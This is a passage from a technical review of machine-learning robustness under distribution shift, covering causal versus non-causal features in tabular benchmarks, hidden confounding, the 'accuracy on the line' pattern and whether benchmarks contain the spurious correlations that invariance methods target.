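| Faults in motors | 69.9 | 78.2 | 70.9 | 99.9 |
| Sentiment in videos | 65.6 | 66.6 | 66.1 | 75.2 |

Dong and colleagues call the gains over ERM marginal and say that ERM often matches or beats the newer methods, but their averages are more favorable to the newer methods. MOOSA, JAT and a third method, CMRF, have a higher mean accuracy than ERM in all ten comparisons with several training environments, counting each combination of inputs separately. MOOSA gains eight points on motor faults, which is hard to call marginal. JAT, which explicitly seeks invariance, gains 0.5 to 4.1 points, which is modest but consistent evidence in its favor.

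However, no method was best everywhere. MBCD had the highest accuracy on kitchens with video and sound but came last on motors, below ERM. The gap to a model trained on the test environment also remains large. On motors, it is more than 20 points even with MOOSA. The comparison did not include IRM or Group DRO.

### Predicting which algorithm will work

Jiang and Teney (2024), in *OOD-Chameleon*, trained a small network to choose the training algorithm best suited to a given dataset. They resampled CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, into hundreds of smaller datasets with different sizes and mixtures of shifts. They then trained models on each one with five algorithms: ERM, Group DRO, oversampling small groups, undersampling large ones, and logit adjustment, which requires a wider margin for small groups. From the results, the network learned to predict which algorithms would do well based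 on a few properties of the dataset, including its size, the strength of the spurious correlation, the imbalance of the labels, and how easily a model can pick up the spurious feature.

The selector was trained only on CelebA, and the table gives worst-group error rates on other datasets. MetaShift consists of photographs of cats and dogs, taken indoors and outdoors.

| Choice of algorithm | CelebA | MetaShift |
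|---|---|---|
| Always ERM | 57.8% | 47.1% |
| Always Group DRO | 52.5% | 45.0% |
| Always undersampling | 49.8% | 40.1% |
| OOD-Chameleon | 47.7% | 39.0% |
| Best choice for each dataset, in hindsight | 44.9% | 36.4% |

ERM is the worst fixed choice here, as expected when performance is measured on the worst group and the groups are unbalanced. The selector beats the best fixed choice by one or two points, so most of the gain over ERM comes from correcting the imbalance at all, and less from choosing the right correction. A simple decision tree did almost as well as the network, and its rules are easy to read. According to them, undersampling suits severe shifts when there are enough data, logit adjustment suits severe shifts when data are scarce, and ERM or oversampling is enough for mild shifts.

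The selector's main inputs can be computed only if someone has identified the spurious attribute, though Jiang and Teney report that the selector stays accurate with estimated attributes. They used two classes and two attribute values, did not include IRM among the candidate methods, and left natural shifts such as those in WILDS to future work.

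## Tabular data and whether causal features transfer better

Researchers can use tabular data to directly test the older idea of predicting a label from its causes. This isn't possible with the image benchmarks used to compare training algorithms, because nobody can say which pixels are causes. Tables have columns like age, income and blood pressure, and doctors and social scientists have often studied which of these affect which. Nastl and Hardt used that research to sort the columns of 16 datasets by their causal relation to the label, then checked whether models that use only the causes transfer better to new environments.

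### Sorting the features

Most of the tasks come from TableShift, a benchmark of tabular data with naturally occurring shifts. They include predicting whether someone has diabetes, is unemployed, receives food stamps, voted in a presidential election or will die in hospital. The environments are regions, schools, types of insurance, levels of education and so on. Nastl and Hardt consulted published research, government sources and a medical practitioner, and sorted the features by these rules:

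- **Causal**: the feature almost certainly affects the label, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for.
- **Arguably causal**: all of the causal features, plus those that the label may also affect in return, plus those with a plausible but uncertain effect.
- **Anti-causal**: the label almost certainly affects the feature, and the reverse is hard to argue for.
- **Other**: everything else.

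In the diabetes task, where the environments are racial groups, the 25 features divide as follows.

| Group | Number | Features include | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4 | Sex, education, marital status, having ever smoked 100 cigarettes | Known risk factors |
| Arguably causal (in addition) | 13 | Body mass index, income, exercise, diet, current smoking | They affect the risk, but a diagnosis can also change them |
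| Anti-causal | 6 | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, stroke, health insurance | Diabetes raises the risk, or gives people a reason to buy insurance |
| Other | 2 | State, year of the survey | No clear direct link |

Age is not among the 25 features, even though diabetes is much more common in older people, so even a perfect sorting of the features would leave out an important cause.

The causal sets are also very small. The causal model for predicting death in hospital uses five of 7,491 features: age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight. The arguably causal set adds the vital signs and blood tests that the practitioner considered most important, which brings it to 1,445 features.

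For each task and each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained 12 kinds of model, or 23 if the task had at least two training environments. These included neural networks, versions of DRO, and boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. They ran 50 hyperparameter trials for each kind of model and kept the trial with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. They then compared the sets of features using the best kinds of model for each, judged partly by accuracy in the new environment. This choice of models uses test data, but in the same way for every set of features.

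### Results on the 16 tasks

In all 16 tasks, the models that used all features had the highest accuracy in both the training environments and the new one, within the margin of error. The models that used the arguably causal features also beat those that used the causal features in all 16.

The size of the difference varies a lot. For predicting whether someone in New England has a high income, accuracy ranges from roughly 60% for a constant guess to 80% with all the features. The causal features for this task are age, sex, race and place of birth, so the causal model doesn't use education or occupation. All the results, including always giving the most common answer, lie between about 95% and 96% on unemployment and between about 82.5% and 83.5% on diabetes. The diabetes task is therefore weak evidence about any kind of feature. When the accuracies on people with and without diabetes are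 averaged, a constant guess scores 50% and the best model only about 55%.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) gives exact averages for six or eight of these tasks (the paper mentions both numbers). The table shows accuracy in the new environments.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
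| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| V-REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

These are averages over five random hyperparameter settings, so they probably understate what IRM and V-REx can do with tuning. Boosted trees gain 6.8 points when the arguably causal features are added to the causal ones, but only another 0.3 when all the remaining features are added. Three of the five methods do slightly worse with all features than with just the causal and arguably causal ones. So most of the difference between "causal" and "all" comes from adding the less certain causes.

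Nastl and Hardt found no sign that causal models, even if less accurate overall, lose less accuracy in a new environment. The drop was significantly smaller with all the features in seven tasks, and with the causal features in only one, predicting deaths in hospital, where the causal model predicted the same outcome for everyone. In seven of the 16 tasks, the causal models did little more than make a constant prediction. Such a prediction is perfectly invariant, but its accuracy can still fall when the label becomes more or less common. In the diabetes task, every model lost between four and five points of accuracy, including the constant prediction.

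Five tasks have anti-causal features, which the theory treats as the most dangerous kind. On their own, these features predicted no better than a constant guess in the training environments, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. But adding them to the causal features improved OOD accuracy in all five tasks, which Nastl and Hardt call astounding. This may be because accuracy can fail to reflect how informative a feature is when one answer is rare. If 3% of people are unemployed, a feature that raises someone's probability of unemployment to 30% is very informative, but the best guess is still "employed". Combined with other features, it can push the probability past 50% and change the guess.

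Nastl and Hardt also tested IRM, V-REx and three related methods on the eight tasks with enough training environments to run them. None of the five beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features on any task. Their accuracy usually fell between that of standard models trained on the causal features and that of standard models trained on the arguably causal ones. Nastl and Hardt leave open whether the methods found a representation similar to the experts' selection or just predicted poorly.

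Algorithms that look for causes in the data mostly returned nothing. Invariant causal prediction returned causes in one of six tasks. PC, which infers a causal graph from patterns of independence, returned some in four of 14, and it misclassified the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment instead of an effect. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* (2026) reports a similar problem in simulations. The Markov boundary is the smallest set of features that makes all the others redundant for predicting the label, and it normally includes effects as well as causes. Giving a model the true boundary often improved its predictions substantially, but boundaries estimated from data rarely beat the full set of features.

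Experts may have misclassified some features, so Nastl and Hardt repeated the comparison with single features removed from the causal sets or added to the arguably causal ones. In most tasks, they also tried 500 random subsets. Only one task, predicting whether students at a new school will solve a problem at the first attempt, had subsets that clearly beat the full set of features. Those subsets all lacked the feature for the skill being tested, such as rounding. That skill is about as clear a cause as any in the study, so this exception doesn't favour causal features.

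### Unstable causes and stable non-causes

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, argue that these results don't contradict causal theory, because the features that Nastl and Hardt call causal are not the stable ones. They took the three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full models and looked at how much each feature's relationship to the label changes between environments. Many of the largest concept shifts were in features from the causal set, including place of birth and race in the income task, and age and difficulties with seeing or thinking in a task about public health insurance. Many non-causal features showed almost no concept shift, so a model with all the features could rely on those.

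Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels are wrong or there are hidden confounders. But the plots they use show one feature at a time, and in theory, only the distribution of the label given all of its causes together has to be stable. Suppose income depended only on education and place of birth, with the same equation everywhere and no hidden variables. If immigrants in New England had more education than immigrants elsewhere, the link between place of birth and income would still differ between regions.

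The health insurance task has a more basic problem. Its environments are people with and without a disability, and the survey counts someone as disabled if they report any of several difficulties, including difficulty seeing or thinking. The environment without disabilities therefore contains nobody with these difficulties, so a model trained on it cannot learn their effect. The features that record these difficulties are then very likely to seem to shift.

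Their simulation shows when causal features would win. The label is

$$y = a x + s\, b^\top r + N(0,1),$$

where $x$ is the causal feature, $r$ contains the non-causal ones, and $s$ is 1 in training. (The equation describes correlations. As a structural equation, it would make $r$ a cause too.) Machlanski and colleagues fitted one linear regression to $x$ alone and another to all the features. With $s = 1$ at test time, the full model was better. With $s = -1$, which reverses the non-causal relationship, the causal model was better.

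To find where the causal model starts to do better, suppose $b^\top r$ is independent of $x$ and has mean zero and variance $v$. The full model's mean squared error is then $1 + (1-s)^2 v$, and the causal model's is $1 + s^2 v$. These are equal at $s = 0.5$, so the causal model has lower error once the non-causal relationship loses more than half of its strength, even if it doesn't reverse. Under these assumptions, the results on the 16 tasks would mean that such relationships mostly keep at least half of their strength from one environment to the next, which seems plausible for neighbouring regions or successive years of a survey.

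The simulation holds the causal relationship fixed by design, so it can't show that the relationship stays fixed in real data. It does show that the theory would predict the tabular results if the non-causal relationships are fairly stable.

### Hidden confounding shift

Reddy and colleagues blame hidden confounders whose distribution differs between environments. For example, state policies may influence both household incomes and who receives food stamps. A shift in the confounders can simultaneously change the distributions of the features and the label and the relationship between them, so neither covariate shift nor label shift describes it.

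They illustrate this with a regression in which pooling the environments reverses the true slope. Here is a simplified version with numbers. Let $U$ be how ill a hospital's patients are, $X$ the dose of a drug and $Y$ the patient's recovery:

$$X = U + N(0,1), \qquad Y = X - 2U + N(0,1).$$

Within any hospital, one more unit of the drug improves recovery by 1. The two training hospitals have $U = -2$ and $U = 2$. The hospital with sicker patients gives higher doses and has worse outcomes, so a regression on the pooled data has a slope of $-0.6$. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. The table also shows the mean squared error at a new hospital with $U = 4$.

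| Predictor | Slope on dose | Error in training | Error at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose, with the true slope | 1 | 17 | 65 |
| Dose, pooled regression | −0.6 | 4.2 | 6.1 |
| Dose and one symptom | 0.11 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Dose and ten symptoms | 0.82 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Dose and the hospital's average dose | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The true slope gives by far the worst predictions because it doesn't reflect how ill the patients are, whereas the reversed slope partly does. Knowing the drug's causal effect therefore doesn't help with prediction here unless one also knows something about $U$.

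Each symptom in the table equals $U$ plus independent noise of variance 1 and has no effect on recovery. The rules above therefore class it as a non-causal feature, but it is a proxy for the confounder. Adding symptoms gives the regression a more accurate measure of how ill the patients are, and the slope on the dose moves towards its true value. Non-causal features can therefore help even under a shift. In the diabetes task, high blood pressure could similarly be a proxy for age, which is missing from the data.

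The last row uses no extra patient measurements. In this example a hospital's average dose reveals $U$ exactly, so the regression can correct for it. Reddy and colleagues did something similar with the mean, spread and quantiles of $X$ in each environment. They recovered the correct sign of the slope, though their predictions remained imperfect. IRM, V-REx and Group DRO did not recover the correct sign and behaved much like pooled regression.

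### The decomposition of predictive information

Reddy and colleagues also make a general argument, in terms of mutual information. $I(A;B)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$, and $I(A;B \mid C)$ is the same quantity when $C$ is already known. Let $\phi$ be the model's features, $\hat Y$ its prediction and $E$ the environment. The prediction's information about the label is what the features contain minus what the prediction leaves unused:

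$$I(Y;\hat Y) = I(\phi;Y) - I(\phi;Y \mid \hat Y).$$

The chain rule for information then gives two ways to bring in the environment:

$$I(\phi;Y) = I(\phi;Y \mid E) + I(Y;E) - I(Y;E \mid \phi),$$
$$I(\phi;Y) = I(\phi;Y \mid E) + I(\phi;E) - I(\phi;E \mid Y).$$

Averaging these two lines and substituting the result gives the decomposition:

$$I(Y;\hat Y) = I(\phi;Y \mid E) + \tfrac12\big[I(Y;E) - I(Y;E \mid \phi) + I(\phi;E) - I(\phi;E \mid Y)\big] - I(\phi;Y \mid \hat Y).$$

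The first term measures how informative the features are within an environment. The bracket contains the shifts in the label, in the label given the features (concept shift), in the features, and in the features given the label. Invariance methods try to reduce some of these shifts. Reddy and colleagues claim that under hidden confounding the bracket is zero if either the features cause the label or the label causes the features. The best strategy would then be to learn the relationships specific to each environment instead of looking for a single invariant one.

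The decomposition is correct, but the proof that the bracket vanishes has a gap. For features that cause the label, it relies on the inequalities $I(Y;E) \ge I(Y;E \mid \phi)$ and $I(\phi;E \mid Y) \ge I(\phi;E)$. By the two lines above, $I(Y;E) - I(Y;E \mid \phi)$ always equals $I(\phi;E) - I(\phi;E \mid Y)$. The first inequality requires this difference to be at least zero and the second requires it to be at most zero, so both hold only when it is zero, which is not true in general. Suppose there are many hospitals like those in the example, with $U$ normally distributed across them with variance 4. The claimed result implies that the dose carries the same amount of information about recovery whether or not we know the hospital, but it carries 0.5 bits if we know the hospital and only about 0.26 bits if we don't.

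The practical advice still holds. About half of the information is lost when the hospital's identity is unknown, which is a good reason to use whatever one knows about the hospital.

The evidence that real tables contain hidden confounding shifts is weaker than it looks. Reddy and colleagues estimated the four kinds of shift on eight of the datasets and reported finding all four, with concept shifts of around 2 on seven datasets. But concept shift measures information about the label, and these labels have only two values, so it cannot exceed one bit. The estimates also violate the chain rule, which requires label shift plus the shift in features given the label to equal covariate shift plus concept shift. For income, the first pair adds up to 0.24 and the second to 2.21. If the other three estimates are about right, the concept shift for income is closer to 0.10. The same calculation gives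 values from 0.02 for unemployment to 0.42 for public health insurance.

Concept shift also has other possible causes. For example, eligibility rules for food stamps can differ between states, which changes how the label depends on its causes. Reddy and colleagues asked GPT-4o for their list of likely confounders, which is a reasonable way to generate hypotheses but doesn't confirm them.

### Using information about the environment

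The hospital's average dose is an example of a more general idea. Zhu and colleagues study posterior drift, which is concept shift large enough to change the best classifier from one environment to another. Their theory compares the lowest possible error rates of three classifiers. One sees only the features, another also sees some description of the environment, and the third knows the environment completely:

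$$R_{\text{pool}} \ \ge\ R_{\text{informed}} \ \ge\ R_{\text{full}}.$$

The description can be the distribution of the features in the new environment, which anyone with a batch of unlabelled records can estimate.

The earlier bound, $\gamma\epsilon/2$, follows from a more general theorem about the first gap. The gain from the description is at most the share of cases where the informed and pooled classifiers disagree, and at least that share multiplied by the most likely label's average lead in probability on those cases. If they disagree on 10% of households and the average lead there is 0.6, the description reduces the error rate by between 6 and 10 percentage points. If the classifiers never disagree, the description can't help, except by making up for a model that is too simple. On the PACS images, for instance, adding a description of the style gained 1.4 points with a small DINOv2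 network but 0.2 with a large one.

Zhu and colleagues use information that IRM discards, and their goal also differs from IRM's. They minimize the average error over environments drawn from one population, so their theorems don't cover an environment unlike any seen in training. In the hospital example, the correction for average dose works at $U = 4$ only because the same linear relationship holds beyond the training range.

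Prashant, Khatami and colleagues, in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, address shifts caused by an unobserved confounder. Reddy and colleagues say the method trains a separate expert for each value of the confounder, and assumes that the values in the test environment have already occurred in training. Gnecco, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Boosted Control Functions*, still look for invariance, but define it more strongly, which allows generalization even when the data don't determine the causal function. This suggests that hidden confounding is a reason to revise the invariance principle, but not necessarily to abandon it.

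### Which explanation fits the tables

The simplest explanation seems to me the best supported: most non-causal relationships in these datasets change too little for discarding them to pay off.

It explains why adding effects of the label helped in all five tasks, and why nearly all random subsets did not beat the full set. Nastl and Hardt similarly suggest that one classifier may be close to the best in every environment, as under covariate shift. The corrected estimates of concept shift are also small for five of the eight datasets.

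Hidden confounders probably also help explain why the causal features are not especially stable, since the causal sets are so incomplete. Including the other features does little harm because they are stable. *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* (Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues, 2026) continues this line of work and argues that boosted trees handle hidden confounding shifts better than specialized OOD methods. But nobody has yet measured how much of the result on the 16 tasks comes from confounding. Posterior drift is most likely to matter for public health insurance, hypertension and the students' exercises, where the corrected concept shifts are largest. Zhu and colleagues did not test their method on these tasks.

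The minimax theorem for causal predictors assumes that the predictor uses all the direct causes, that the label's equation stays fixed, and that shifts can be unlimited. None of these papers disputes the theorem, but they differ over which condition fails. Machlanski and colleagues argue that the shifts in non-causal features are too small and that some causes are probably missing. Reddy and colleagues focus on the missing causes and concede that no finite set of proxies can fully replace them. Nastl and Hardt add that the label's equation may change. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less so in California. If such changes are common, even a predictor that used every direct cause would not be stable.

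Nastl and Hardt do point to a case where causal reasoning should help. Researchers trained a model to find pneumonia patients at low enough risk to be treated at home. In the data, patients with asthma died less often than others because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. If hospitals followed a model that had learned this pattern, they would send these patients home without the treatment that had kept them alive. The shift comes from hospitals acting on the prediction, and more data from the same hospitals would only reinforce the error.

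## Whether the benchmarks contain the shifts these methods are for

In the pneumonia example, acting on the prediction turns a useful correlation into a dangerous one. An invariant model can beat ERM only on test data where some correlation from training no longer holds, because if they all hold, ERM is right to use them all. ERM's good record on images and tables could therefore mean that the specialized methods don't work, or that the tests lack the shifts those methods were designed for.

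### Accuracy on the line

Much of the case that spurious features rarely matter rests on a pattern called accuracy on the line. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours and random forests to large neural networks. For each pair of datasets, they did the following:

1. Train many models on the same distribution, varying the architecture, hyperparameters, amount of data and random seed.
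2. Measure each model's accuracy on held-out data from that distribution and on data from a different one.
3. Plot one accuracy against the other, with one point per model, and fit a line.

Both axes use the probit scale $\Phi^{-1}$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. It maps 50% to 0, 84.1% to 1 and 97.7% to 2, which spreads out values near 100%. The table shows how much of the variance the line explains.

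| Training data | Test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | New images collected in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | New images collected in a similar way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Camera-trap photographs, pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera-trap photographs, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

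The models lose accuracy on the new data, often a lot, but the loss is predictable from their accuracy on the original data. Longer training, more data and different hyperparameters change both accuracies along the same linear trend.

If some models had gained in-distribution accuracy from a feature that fails in the new data, they would have lower OOD accuracy than models that didn't use it. The points would scatter, or even slope downwards. Since this seldom happened, many researchers concluded that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. Miller and colleagues were more careful, leaving open whether raising in-distribution accuracy is the best way to raise OOD accuracy, and they reported exceptions. On tissue slides from a new hospital, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

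### When a shift makes a spurious feature harmful

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the pattern comes from the choice of test data. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about this work from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, gives the example of a model that looks for collapsed lungs in chest x-rays. Many of the positive images show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will miss undiagnosed patients. But it will do well on x-rays from a second hospital if most of the positive images there show tubes too, so a benchmark made from those two hospitals would not reveal the problem.

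Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues call a benchmark misspecified if models that use all the correlations in the training data still generalize well. Let $f_{\text{all}}$ be the most accurate predictor on the training distribution, and $f_{\text{inv}}$ the most accurate one that uses only invariant features. One can then write the requirement for a well-specified benchmark as

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f_{\text{inv}}) > \mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f_{\text{all}}).$$

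According to an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, this happens only when the spurious correlation reverses or its signal-to-noise ratio falls far enough.

For a small numerical case, let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance, with one invariant and one spurious feature:

$$z_c \sim N(y,\ 1), \qquad z_s \sim N(my,\ s^2).$$

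In training, $m = 1$ and $s^2 = 1$. The best predictor is then the sign of $z_c + z_s$, which is right $\Phi(\sqrt 2) = 92.1\%$ of the time. The sign of $z_c$ alone is right $\Phi(1) = 84.1\%$ of the time in every environment. In a new environment, the first predictor's accuracy is $\Phi\big((1+m)/\sqrt{1+s^2}\big)$, so the benchmark is well specified exactly when

$$\frac{1+m}{\sqrt{1+s^2}} < 1.$$

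| Spurious feature at test time | Both features | Invariant feature only | Well specified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 92.1% | 84.1% | no |
| Weaker ($m = 0.7$) | 88.5% | 84.1% | no |
| Much noisier ($s^2 = 8$) | 74.8% | 84.1% | yes |
| Uninformative ($m = 0$) | 76.0% | 84.1% | yes |
| Reversed ($m = -1$) | 50.0% | 84.1% | yes |

The break-even points are $m = 0.41$ with the noise unchanged, and $s^2 = 3$ with the mean unchanged. So the correlation has to lose more than half its strength, but it doesn't have to reverse. The second row also shows that accuracy can drop on a benchmark that isn't well specified.

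Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues report that accuracy on the line disappears when their conditions hold. This result must depend on which models one compares. Suppose that every model in the example weights both features equally, but that worse models extract them less accurately, which adds noise of variance $t$ to the sum. Their in-distribution accuracy is $\Phi(2/\sqrt{2+t})$. If the spurious feature becomes uninformative, their OOD accuracy is $\Phi(1/\sqrt{2+t})$. On probit axes these models lie exactly on a line of slope one half. The invariant predictor would beat all of them on the new data, but it would appear only as a single point above the line, and only if it had been trained and included. A line is therefore good evidence of misspecification only if the models differ in how much they rely on the spurious feature.

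*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) suggests that the usual collections of models are too uniform. A generative classifier learns what the inputs for each label look like, then picks the label that makes a new input most likely. On CelebA and the toxic comments in CivilComments, these classifiers had higher OOD accuracy than the trend for ordinary classifiers would predict, even though all tuning used in-distribution data.

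### Which benchmarks pass

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited the leading datasets and found that most show accuracy on the line, so most fail by their standard. Stanford HAI says these include many of the image datasets in DomainBed and WILDS. In a follow-up, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy in the usual test environments is 0.81 on PACS, 0.89 on Terra Incognita and 0.98 on CivilComments.

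Colored MNIST contains the kind of shift these methods are for, but only when the environment with the reversed colours is held out. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) shows that one added training environment can change this. Adding an environment where colour predicts the label correctly 70% of the time left worst-case accuracy far below typical accuracy, while adding one where it does so only 20% of the time nearly closed the gap. After the first addition, colour is right in 80% of the pooled training data, compared with 75% for shape. After the second, colour is right in only 63%, so shape is the better predictor for ERM to learn.

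Two other datasets are hard to classify. CivilComments fails on average accuracy, but in the WILDS comparison ERM's worst-group accuracy was 14 points lower than Group DRO's, so the classification depends on the measure as well as the data. For the tissue slides, Miller and colleagues found a wide scatter, whereas Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found correlations of 0.99 and 0.80 for two hospitals. The rank correlations, which are less sensitive to a few very bad models, are only 0.81 and 0.48.

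Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions when building future benchmarks, meaning outside events, such as a pandemic, that change the correlations. They also advise against averaging results across datasets, because the average can hide a method's gain on one well-specified dataset among six others.

### Test examples on which better models do worse

A dataset that shows accuracy on the line overall may still contain many examples where a spurious feature does harm. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues built a method called OODSelect to find them:

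1. Train hundreds or thousands of models on the same training environments.
2. Record which test examples each model classifies correctly.
3. Give each test example a weight between 0 and 1. Use gradient descent to make the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the weighted examples as negative as possible, with a penalty that keeps the total weight close to a chosen size.
4. Measure the correlation again on models that played no part in the selection.

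The table shows the largest subsets with a correlation of $-0.3$ or below.

| Test data | Correlation, all examples | Size of subset | Share of test data | Correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest x-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 25,000 | 47% | −0.96 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 | 41% | −0.62 |
| VLCS | 0.94 (random subset) | 800 | 30% | −0.33 |
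| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 | 27% | −0.54 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 1,500 | 25% | −0.40 |
| PACS | 0.81 | 250 | 6% | about −0.3 |

The selected camera-trap photographs include bobcats that are partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the rest look more like the training data, with bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight. The selected chest x-rays include a higher share of patients with certain conditions of the lung lining (68%, compared with 61% overall), but almost the same share of x-rays without any finding. Other subsets are harder to describe. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues asked AI models to describe them and got inconsistent answers. One answer described images from VLCS, a dataset of ordinary photographs, as "x-ray or radiographic".

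### How much the search could produce by itself

A search over thousands of examples for a negative correlation will find one by chance if there are few models. Testing on held-out models mostly solves this problem. Random subsets also keep the strong positive correlation. Held-out models can share quirks with the ones used for selection, so Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with different architecture families. On the chest x-rays, the correlation changed in strength but stayed negative.

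Mislabelled test examples are a more serious concern. If a photograph of a coyote has the label "dog", better models will more often answer "coyote" and be marked wrong. This produces a negative correlation without any spurious feature, and new models will reproduce it because the wrong label remains. As a check, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues looked at the examples that the largest number of models got wrong. The correlation on small subsets of these was 0.00, so they conclude that OODSelect finds more than general difficulty or label noise.

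That check is weaker than it looks. A correlation of exactly zero probably means that every model got every example wrong, which leaves no variation to correlate. In larger subsets of hard examples, the correlation was often negative ($-0.44$ for 7,500 chest x-rays and $-0.51$ for 500 slides from hospital 5). OODSelect reached $-0.98$ and $-0.87$ at the same sizes, so difficulty alone doesn't explain its results, but wrong labels could explain part of them.

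The sizes of the subsets are also easy to misread, because a correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, not how steep the line is. Suppose better models do worse on 1,000 examples, and every model is right on another 54,000. The correlation over all 55,000 is then close to $-1$, though fewer than 2% of the examples contribute to it. OODSelect has to select a fixed number of examples, so it may well include many neutral ones like these. The 77% for chest x-rays is therefore not an estimate of how many patients a spurious feature harms. Accuracy on the subset is more informative. On Terra Incognita, some models scored near or below chance on the selected images, which suggests a real failure.

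Outliers affect the conclusion in at least one case. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues say that their conclusions stay the same when they use rank correlations. This is true for the chest x-rays and CivilComments, but not for the 60,000 slides from hospital 5, where the rank correlation is $+0.28$.

The evidence shows that a strong overall correlation can hide examples on which better models do worse. It is less clear how common these examples are, or how often a spurious feature is the reason better models do worse on them. The preprint said that the line "is often" an artifact of pooling different examples. The published abstract says that it "can be" one, which fits the evidence better. A good next test would be to define a subset by a rule, such as infrared images of partly hidden animals, and see whether better models also do worse on new images that fit the rule.

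### How label noise reverses the line

Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the pattern. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on Colored MNIST with different amounts of label noise, until the networks fitted every training example. With little noise, in-distribution and OOD accuracy rose together, but with a lot of noise, models with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower OOD accuracy.

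They found the same on satellite images in which the region correlates with the label. They added label noise to the training data with a probability of 0.5 and trained more than 400 networks. Among networks that memorized the noisy labels, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy were negatively correlated. The correlation was positive without noise, and positive but weaker for networks that did not fit all the noisy labels, for example because training stopped early. In these experiments, spurious correlations alone did not make it negative.

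Sanyal and colleagues argue that a model can only memorize a wrong label by using features irrelevant to the task. Each such feature has a small weight, but the weights add up. Suppose a linear classifier puts a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 irrelevant features and gives no example a score above 5. If a shift moves each feature by 1 on average in the direction that lowers the score, the total drops by 10, and practically every positive example is misclassified. With 25 such features, the score would drop by only 2.5. They prove a general version of this result for linear classifiers. More data doesn't necessarily help, because a larger dataset with the same noise rate contains more wrong labels to memorize. In their linear simulations with label noise, larger datasets raised in-distribution accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy.

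Noise with a probability of 0.5 is extreme, so these results don't show that the line slopes downwards for typical datasets. Where it does, choosing models by in-distribution accuracy, as most benchmarks do, selects the model that does worst out of distribution.

### Shifts in where the data come from

Provenance shift is a case where ERM clearly fails. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a change in the relationship between the source of a record and its label. Suppose a model is trained to detect mentions of drug abuse in clinical notes from two sites, and one site selected patients likely to have such notes. If that site later switches to ordinary patients, a model that recognizes its notes, perhaps by a characteristic acronym, will overestimate drug abuse there.

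Let $X^\perp$ be the parts of a note that don't depend on the label, and $Z$ its source. What a model can learn from these parts is

$$P(Y \mid X^\perp) = \sum_z P(Y \mid Z = z)\, P(Z = z \mid X^\perp).$$

The second factor, recognizing the source, works as well after the shift as before. The prediction fails because the first factor has changed.

The toolkit extends DomainBed to text. It resamples datasets to produce any chosen correlation between source and label in training and at test time, and it includes 19 algorithms, among them IRM, Group DRO, CORAL and simple resampling. Tan and colleagues report that ERM fails under these shifts, and that oracle selection, which uses test data to choose among checkpoints, doesn't prevent the failure, perhaps because the network learns to use the source early and never stops, so no checkpoint is good. Removing the correlation between source and label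 from the training data remained a strong baseline among the correction methods.

To see what this correction can gain, suppose 80% of the notes from site A mention drug abuse, compared with 20% of those from site B. The style of a note always reveals its site, and a clue in the text predicts the label correctly 75% of the time at both sites. ERM predicts from the site, which is right 80% of the time. Resampling each site to have equal numbers of both labels makes the site useless for prediction, so the model has to use the clue.

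| Notes that mention drug abuse at deployment | ERM | ERM on balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| 80% at A, 20% at B | 80% | 75% |
| 50% at both | 50% | 75% |
| 20% at A, 80% at B | 20% | 75% |

Real notes contain better clues than this, so the real differences are probably smaller.

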